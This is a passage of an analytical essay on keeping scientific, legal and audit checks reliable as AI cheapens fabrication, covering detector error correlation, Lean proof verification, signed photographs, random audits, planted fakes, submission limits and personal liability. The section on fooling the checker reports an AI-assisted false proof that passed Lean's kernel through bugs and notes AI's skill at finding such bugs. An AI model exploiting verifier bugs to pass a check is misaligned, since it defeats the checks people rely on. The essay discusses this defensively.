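One reason for optimism is that AI makes thorough checks practical. No team could have checked 97.1 million biomedical references by hand, and ICLR could not have asked its reviewers to look up every reference in 19,525 submissions. Checkers should also improve. The models in Kim and colleagues' test are no longer the strongest, and the two Anthropic models with the most recent training data already handled new papers much better than most of the others.

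But the software mostly saves people the work of searching, and someone still has to judge each flag. If submissions double and the error rates stay the same, the number of flags doubles too. Mo and colleagues also expect fabricators to adapt as particular checks become routine.

Adding more AI checkers helps less if they all miss the same things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two text detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Their false alarms were unrelated, with 5,278 pages flagged by both, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But on AI text, they tended to catch and miss the same items.

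An institution can therefore protect innocent authors well by acting only when two such detectors agree. If each wrongly flags 1% of human texts, both will wrongly flag the same text only about once in 10,000. ICLR took this approach when it looked for AI-written reviews. But a second detector adds less to the catch rate than one might hope. If each misses 20% of AI texts, both would miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they had identical blind spots.

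The same problem could arise when a fabricator and a journal use similar models. A model may invent a result because it resembles what papers usually report, and a similar model may accept it for the same reason. The evidence is indirect. In Kim and colleagues' test, models from several companies struggled with the same kinds of false reference, mainly those with slightly wrong titles or swapped authors. In the *BadScientist* experiments, AI reviewers accepted many fabricated papers.

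Checking against an outside record, such as a library database, avoids much of this risk. Invented patient data are harder to check because a journal usually has no such record. A stronger model might detect subtler oddities in the numbers, but detecting a good enough fabrication requires information from a source other than the author.

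## Which safeguards keep working as attacks get cheaper?

A safeguard scales if better AI doesn't make it much easier to defeat and the checker's work grows more slowly than the number of submissions. AI text detectors fail the first condition because one new model can evade a detector that has worked well for years. Careful expert reading fails the second because twice as many manuscripts take twice as many hours.

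A safeguard whose total cost rises with each item checked can still keep working if someone other than the institution doing the checking pays for it. Test centres need more seats as candidate numbers grow, but candidates pay to sit the exam. Asking a bank to confirm a balance takes some work each time, but the audited company pays for this work through the auditor's fee.

### Claims that a computer can check

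No mathematician can personally check every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A proof assistant is software that does the checking instead. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language with exact rules. Lean breaks the proof into small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, a definition or a theorem it has already checked. If a proof replaces −(a − b) with −a − b, the kernel rejects it, because the right answer is −a + b. A human referee might miss that slip on page 40 of a well-written paper, but the kernel checks only the formal proof, so good prose can't hide the error.

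Writing proofs this way used to take too long for ordinary research. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI can now translate a written proof into Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

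This moves most of the work from the reviewer to the author. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, has about 2.5 million lines, and one new checker gets through all of it in about 100 seconds, according to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

The largest trial so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. No group of referees could keep up with that pace. About 45% of the manuscripts included Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

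OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean catches errors. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error would probably have been in that group even if Lean made no difference.

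Old proofs provide better evidence. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of journal pages written by about a hundred mathematicians. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in one of the published arguments while translating the proof into Lean, and had to use a different argument.

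### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement matches the paper's wording.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a highest value somewhere. Translated correctly, the theorem is that there is one point where the function is at least as high as it is at every other point. If the translator swaps the order of two phrases, it becomes the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a very short proof of this claim, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified the real theorem.

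Some mistakes in stating a theorem come to light because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that make a theorem easier to prove, because a valid proof won't reveal them.

According to Xena, around 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper says it proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but readers may assume it does.

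An expert can usually compare a Lean statement with the written one quickly, but this gets harder when the statement relies on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. For the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Shared libraries help because experts need to check each definition only once before thousands of papers can use it. A badly built library would spread its mistakes just as widely. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

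Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. They also show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof.

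This objection matters less if the goal is only to decide whether a theorem is true. If a person has confirmed that the Lean statement is right, the theorem is proved, even if the Lean proof takes a different route from the paper. The impossibility result is also about all possible texts, and a mathematician needs to check only one statement at a time. But the objection is serious for anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, because Lean checks the formal proof, not the prose.

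### Can AI fool the checker itself?

In July 2026 a mathematician published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of an independent checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug one hour after receiving a report of it, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

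AI is good at finding such bugs, so Lean doesn't automatically pass the first half of the scaling test. The developers responded by running several independent checkers and proving mathematically that some of them work. Claude wrote one of these checkers and its proof of correctness under heavy human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the software that runs it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used this checker to verify an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, when the proof appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

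Defenders can stay ahead here because each fix permanently removes an error and everyone can use the same checker. The size of proofs is a harder problem. When Xena's author tried to run Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he quickly ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. According to de Moura, the current way of using independent checkers doesn't scale to the largest proofs, some of which now exceed 50 million lines. A journal that relied on an author's own computers for the check would give up some of its independence.

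Lean passes the test for mathematics, apart from these giant projects, but very little of what the five institutions check is mathematics. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, that a company's accounts add up or that a paper's code produces its reported results, but these checks don't show that a patient existed or that a warehouse contains the stock.

### Photographs signed at capture

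Cryptographic signing connects a file to the device that made it. A camera holds a secret number called a private key, and its maker certifies a matching public key. The camera uses the private key and the image data to calculate a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the camera signed that exact data, and changing one pixel makes the check fail.

A better image generator doesn't help a forger produce a valid digital signature. They would need to steal a key, tamper with a camera or find a weakness in the mathematics behind the signature. A computer can check a signature in almost no time, so a court or auditor can check many more images with little extra work.

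The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record to a file showing where it came from and how people have edited it. Google, OpenAI and TikTok use the standard (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* applies a C2PA signature at capture, and Sony recently began selling licences for it to individual photographers (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

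In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system for authenticating photos on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA is vulnerable at every point in the editing chain and can endanger photographers by tying an image to a public identity. In Apple's system, the camera sensor signs the raw data before any software touches them. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and add a signature that is the same for every user. According to Apple's description in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone also collects cryptographic timestamps every 15 minutes on average, and those from before and after a photo prove when it was taken. Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from a compromised sensor.

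Apple's system is probably harder to tamper with, but everyone who relies on it has to trust Apple. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers worry the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

### What a signature leaves out

A camera's signature proves that the camera took the photo, but not that the scene was what it seemed. A genuine, signed photo can still show a forged invoice, or a packing machine that an executive borrowed for an afternoon and photographed in his own factory.

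A forger can also display an AI image on a screen and photograph the screen. Better AI makes this attack more convincing. Sony says its cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but its technical paper doesn't say whether it checks for photographs of screens, according to Gregory.

Signed records are also easy to lose. Many apps and websites remove them when someone uploads a file, and a screenshot doesn't keep them. Most photos don't have a signature anyway, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery. Sony's system doesn't cover video, and almost everything at issue in the court cases about disputed recordings was video or audio.

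A missing signature will become stronger evidence that a photo is fake if signing becomes normal. Suppose 5% of disputed photos are fake, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If cameras sign 1% of genuine photos, an unsigned photo still has about a 5% chance of being fake. If they sign 90%, that chance rises to about 34%, even though the unsigned photos themselves are no different. A judge would be right to trust unsigned photos less, but this would disadvantage people who have old phones or whose only copy of a photo came through a messaging app.

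American evidence rules may already be moving in this direction. According to Brinsa, Capra has proposed listing facts that could support a deepfake challenge under the draft Rule 901(c), including missing metadata and the absence of the original file. Those facts can be useful clues, but a tenant's genuine recording of a threat from her landlord might lack both, while the landlord's company could afford equipment that signs everything. The rule would be fairer if its official note said that a missing signature isn't enough by itself to support a challenge.

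Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for recording trustworthy footage about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Signing is still best at helping people with genuine evidence prove that it is real, and does much less to expose fakes.

### Checking a few items thoroughly

An institution that can't examine every item properly can either skim them all or fully check a few chosen at random. Suppose it receives 1,000 submissions and has 500 hours to check them. As in the earlier examples, a successful fake is worth 3,000 and costs 5 to make.

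| | Skim all 1,000 | Fully check a random 50 (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item checked | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Share of fakes caught when checked | 30% | 95% |
| Share of all fakes caught | 30% | 4.75% |
| Share of honest submitters wrongly accused | 5% | 0.005% |
| Penalty | 500 | 80,000 |
| Average result of a fake | Gains 1,945 | Loses about 950 |

The random checks catch far fewer fakes but deter forgers because the penalty is heavy. If the penalty were only 500, the checks would be worse than skimming, and a forger would earn about 2,830 per fake on average.

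The heavy penalty won't work with skimming, because an honest submitter would lose an average of 4,000, more than the 3,000 they hoped to gain. Under the random checks, an honest submitter would lose an average of 4 from the same penalty. A full check can justify a severe penalty because it produces solid evidence.

The random checks also work well against people who submit in bulk. A paper mill that sent in 50 fakes would have a 91% chance of having at least one caught. If the institution then examined everything else from the same source, it could find the rest. To do this, it would have to recognise that the submissions are connected, which is harder if the mill uses many names.

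Better AI doesn't weaken a full check that uses independent evidence, such as original laboratory records, a call to the bank or an interview with the author, but it may well weaken one that only involves reading the same document for longer. If cheaper attacks double submissions and an institution still checks 50 items, it will catch only about 2.4% of fakes, and the penalty needed to deter forgers will rise from about 60,000 to 123,000. Random checks can deter forgers as submissions grow, but only until the necessary penalty becomes unreasonably severe.

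Deterrence may not work this neatly. People don't always respond to small risks, and a forger who has never heard of anyone getting caught may ignore a one-in-twenty chance. A journal can't fine anyone 80,000. Its heaviest penalty is to report the author to an employer, who may do nothing. Still, the pollution audits in Gujarat are encouraging, since repeat measurements were one part of the package that worked there.

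A sensible institution would combine a quick automated check of everything, which finds careless errors, with random deep checks, which put competent forgers at risk of being caught. Checking suspicious items more often is also reasonable, as long as some checks stay completely random, because forgers can learn what looks suspicious and avoid it.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted fakes

An institution can estimate how many fakes get past it by planting some of its own. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. A journal could mix manuscripts fabricated by a trusted team with real submissions and count how many of the fakes its reviewers catch.

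If the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted fakes, their catch rate is about 60%, and probably between 46% and 74%. With 200 planted fakes, the range would narrow to roughly 53–67%. If the journal also caught 30 fakes it hadn't planted that year, it could estimate that it received about 50 and published about 20. Planting genuine items that look odd would measure false rejections in the same way.

If the planted fakes are clumsier than the real ones, the estimate will make the institution look safer than it is, so the institution has to update the planted ones as AI improves. The British university test with secretly submitted AI answers used this method, and the university learned more from it than it could have from its count of detected cheats.

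Planted fakes also give checkers a reason to check carefully. A peer reviewer might read the data more closely if one paper in 50 is a planted fake and the editor will know who missed it.

But each planted manuscript wastes hours of volunteers' time, and reviewers may resent the deception unless they have agreed to it in general terms. Such tests are also unacceptable in some settings. A court can't plant a forged recording in a real trial, where someone's liberty may depend on the verdict, but it could use one to train judges. Audit regulators could similarly give firms mock files containing known forgeries.

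### Limiting who can submit

Instead of checking better, an institution can make it harder to submit.

| Limit | What it does well | How an adversary gets round it | Who it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Puts a price on every attempt | Pays it, if the gain is large | People without money |
| Cap per person | Stops one person sending dozens | Uses many names | Honest people with a lot to submit |
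| Verified identity | Stops banned people returning under new names | Uses a willing real person | People without documents, or with reason to stay anonymous |
| Endorsement by a known member | Makes someone with a reputation vouch for a newcomer | Buys or trades endorsements | People without connections |

Fees have to be high to deter fraud. In the earlier example, where an institution caught 70% of fakes, a fake still earned 545 on average. A fee of 545 would remove that profit, but every honest submitter would have to pay it too. A deposit of about 780 would work equally well if submitters lost it only when the institution caught them cheating. Honest submitters would get their money back, although some couldn't afford the deposit.

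A smaller fee can still reduce flooding, since people who submit carelessly and in bulk expect little from each attempt. Fee waivers like those in American courts seem the right compromise for a body that people have a right to use, but somebody has to check the waiver applications too.

Caps on submissions per person cost very little to run and don't affect most people. But they do little when growth comes from many people each submitting slightly more, as NIH found when applications hit a record despite its cap. A general cap on court claims would be hard to defend, because one person can have many valid claims.

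Verified identity makes caps and bans enforceable. The checker verifies each person only once, so the work grows with the number of people rather than the number of submissions. Better AI threatens remote identity checks, where the checker may be looking at a deepfake, much more than in-person checks. Companies need verifying too. Retraction Watch reports that a research company that offered it a guest post and called itself "never AI" turned out to be entirely AI.

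Identity checks can also shut out people who may have good reason not to give a name, such as whistleblowers or photographers in war zones. Gregory praises Apple for keeping trust in an image separate from the photographer's identity. Similarly, a trusted body could confirm to an editor that a submitter is a real person who hasn't reached the cap, without revealing who it is.

Endorsement takes the checker little effort because existing members do the vetting. arXiv already asks some new authors to find an established one who will endorse them. But insiders can be part of the fraud, as the PLOS ONE editors who passed each other's papers were. Of the four limits, endorsement is the most unfair to unknown researchers. A student at a famous university can ask a professor, while someone equally able at a small college may know nobody who can endorse them. If AI has helped outsiders do good research,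 this limit would exclude the people it has helped most.

Journals should probably start with verified identity and a generous submission cap, which exclude few honest people. If they also require endorsements, they should probably offer newcomers another way in. Courts have less freedom to restrict access, because turning away a valid claim does more harm than receiving a weak one.

### Holding people personally liable

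Personal liability holds a named person responsible for what they submit. It adds almost nothing to the cost of each check, and better AI doesn't reduce the penalty.

Liability works best on licensed professionals. A lawyer or auditor signs the work under a real name, answers to a regulator, and has a career to lose. If a licence is worth 1 million in future earnings, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 50,000, far more than most lawyers could gain from one false filing. Liability still depends on someone detecting the fraud. And if the penalties are so severe that a client's forgery could ruin an auditor, the auditor may refuse honest clients who look risky.

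The stated penalty matters little for people whom nobody can identify or reach. If an institution can collect its 80,000 penalty from only one adversary in 50, the average penalty is 1,600. In the example with random deep checks, a fake would then earn almost 2,800 instead of losing 950.

Paper mills often operate from a different country than the journals they deceive. After Retraction Watch exposed one network, a preprint server withdrew three manuscripts by an author linked to the mill, and a student association removed him from its editorial board. These consequences are mild for a paper mill, but a journal can't do much more.

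An employer or health ministry can end a doctor's career in a way that a foreign journal editor can't. In July 2026, China's National Health Commission disclosed 28 cases of research misconduct, some involving the buying and selling of papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Those cases are few compared with the more than 32,000 suspected paper-mill papers that experts have listed worldwide. Journals could make more use of employers' and governments' power to punish misconduct by routinely sending them evidence.

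AI also lets people avoid the professionals who used to be liable for dishonest claims. Someone who wanted to bring a complicated lawsuit once needed a lawyer, who had reason to refuse a dishonest claim because filing it put their licence at risk. Now that person can draft the complaint with AI. A court could restore the lawyer's check by requiring a lawyer's signature on every complaint, but people who can't afford a lawyer would then be unable to sue.
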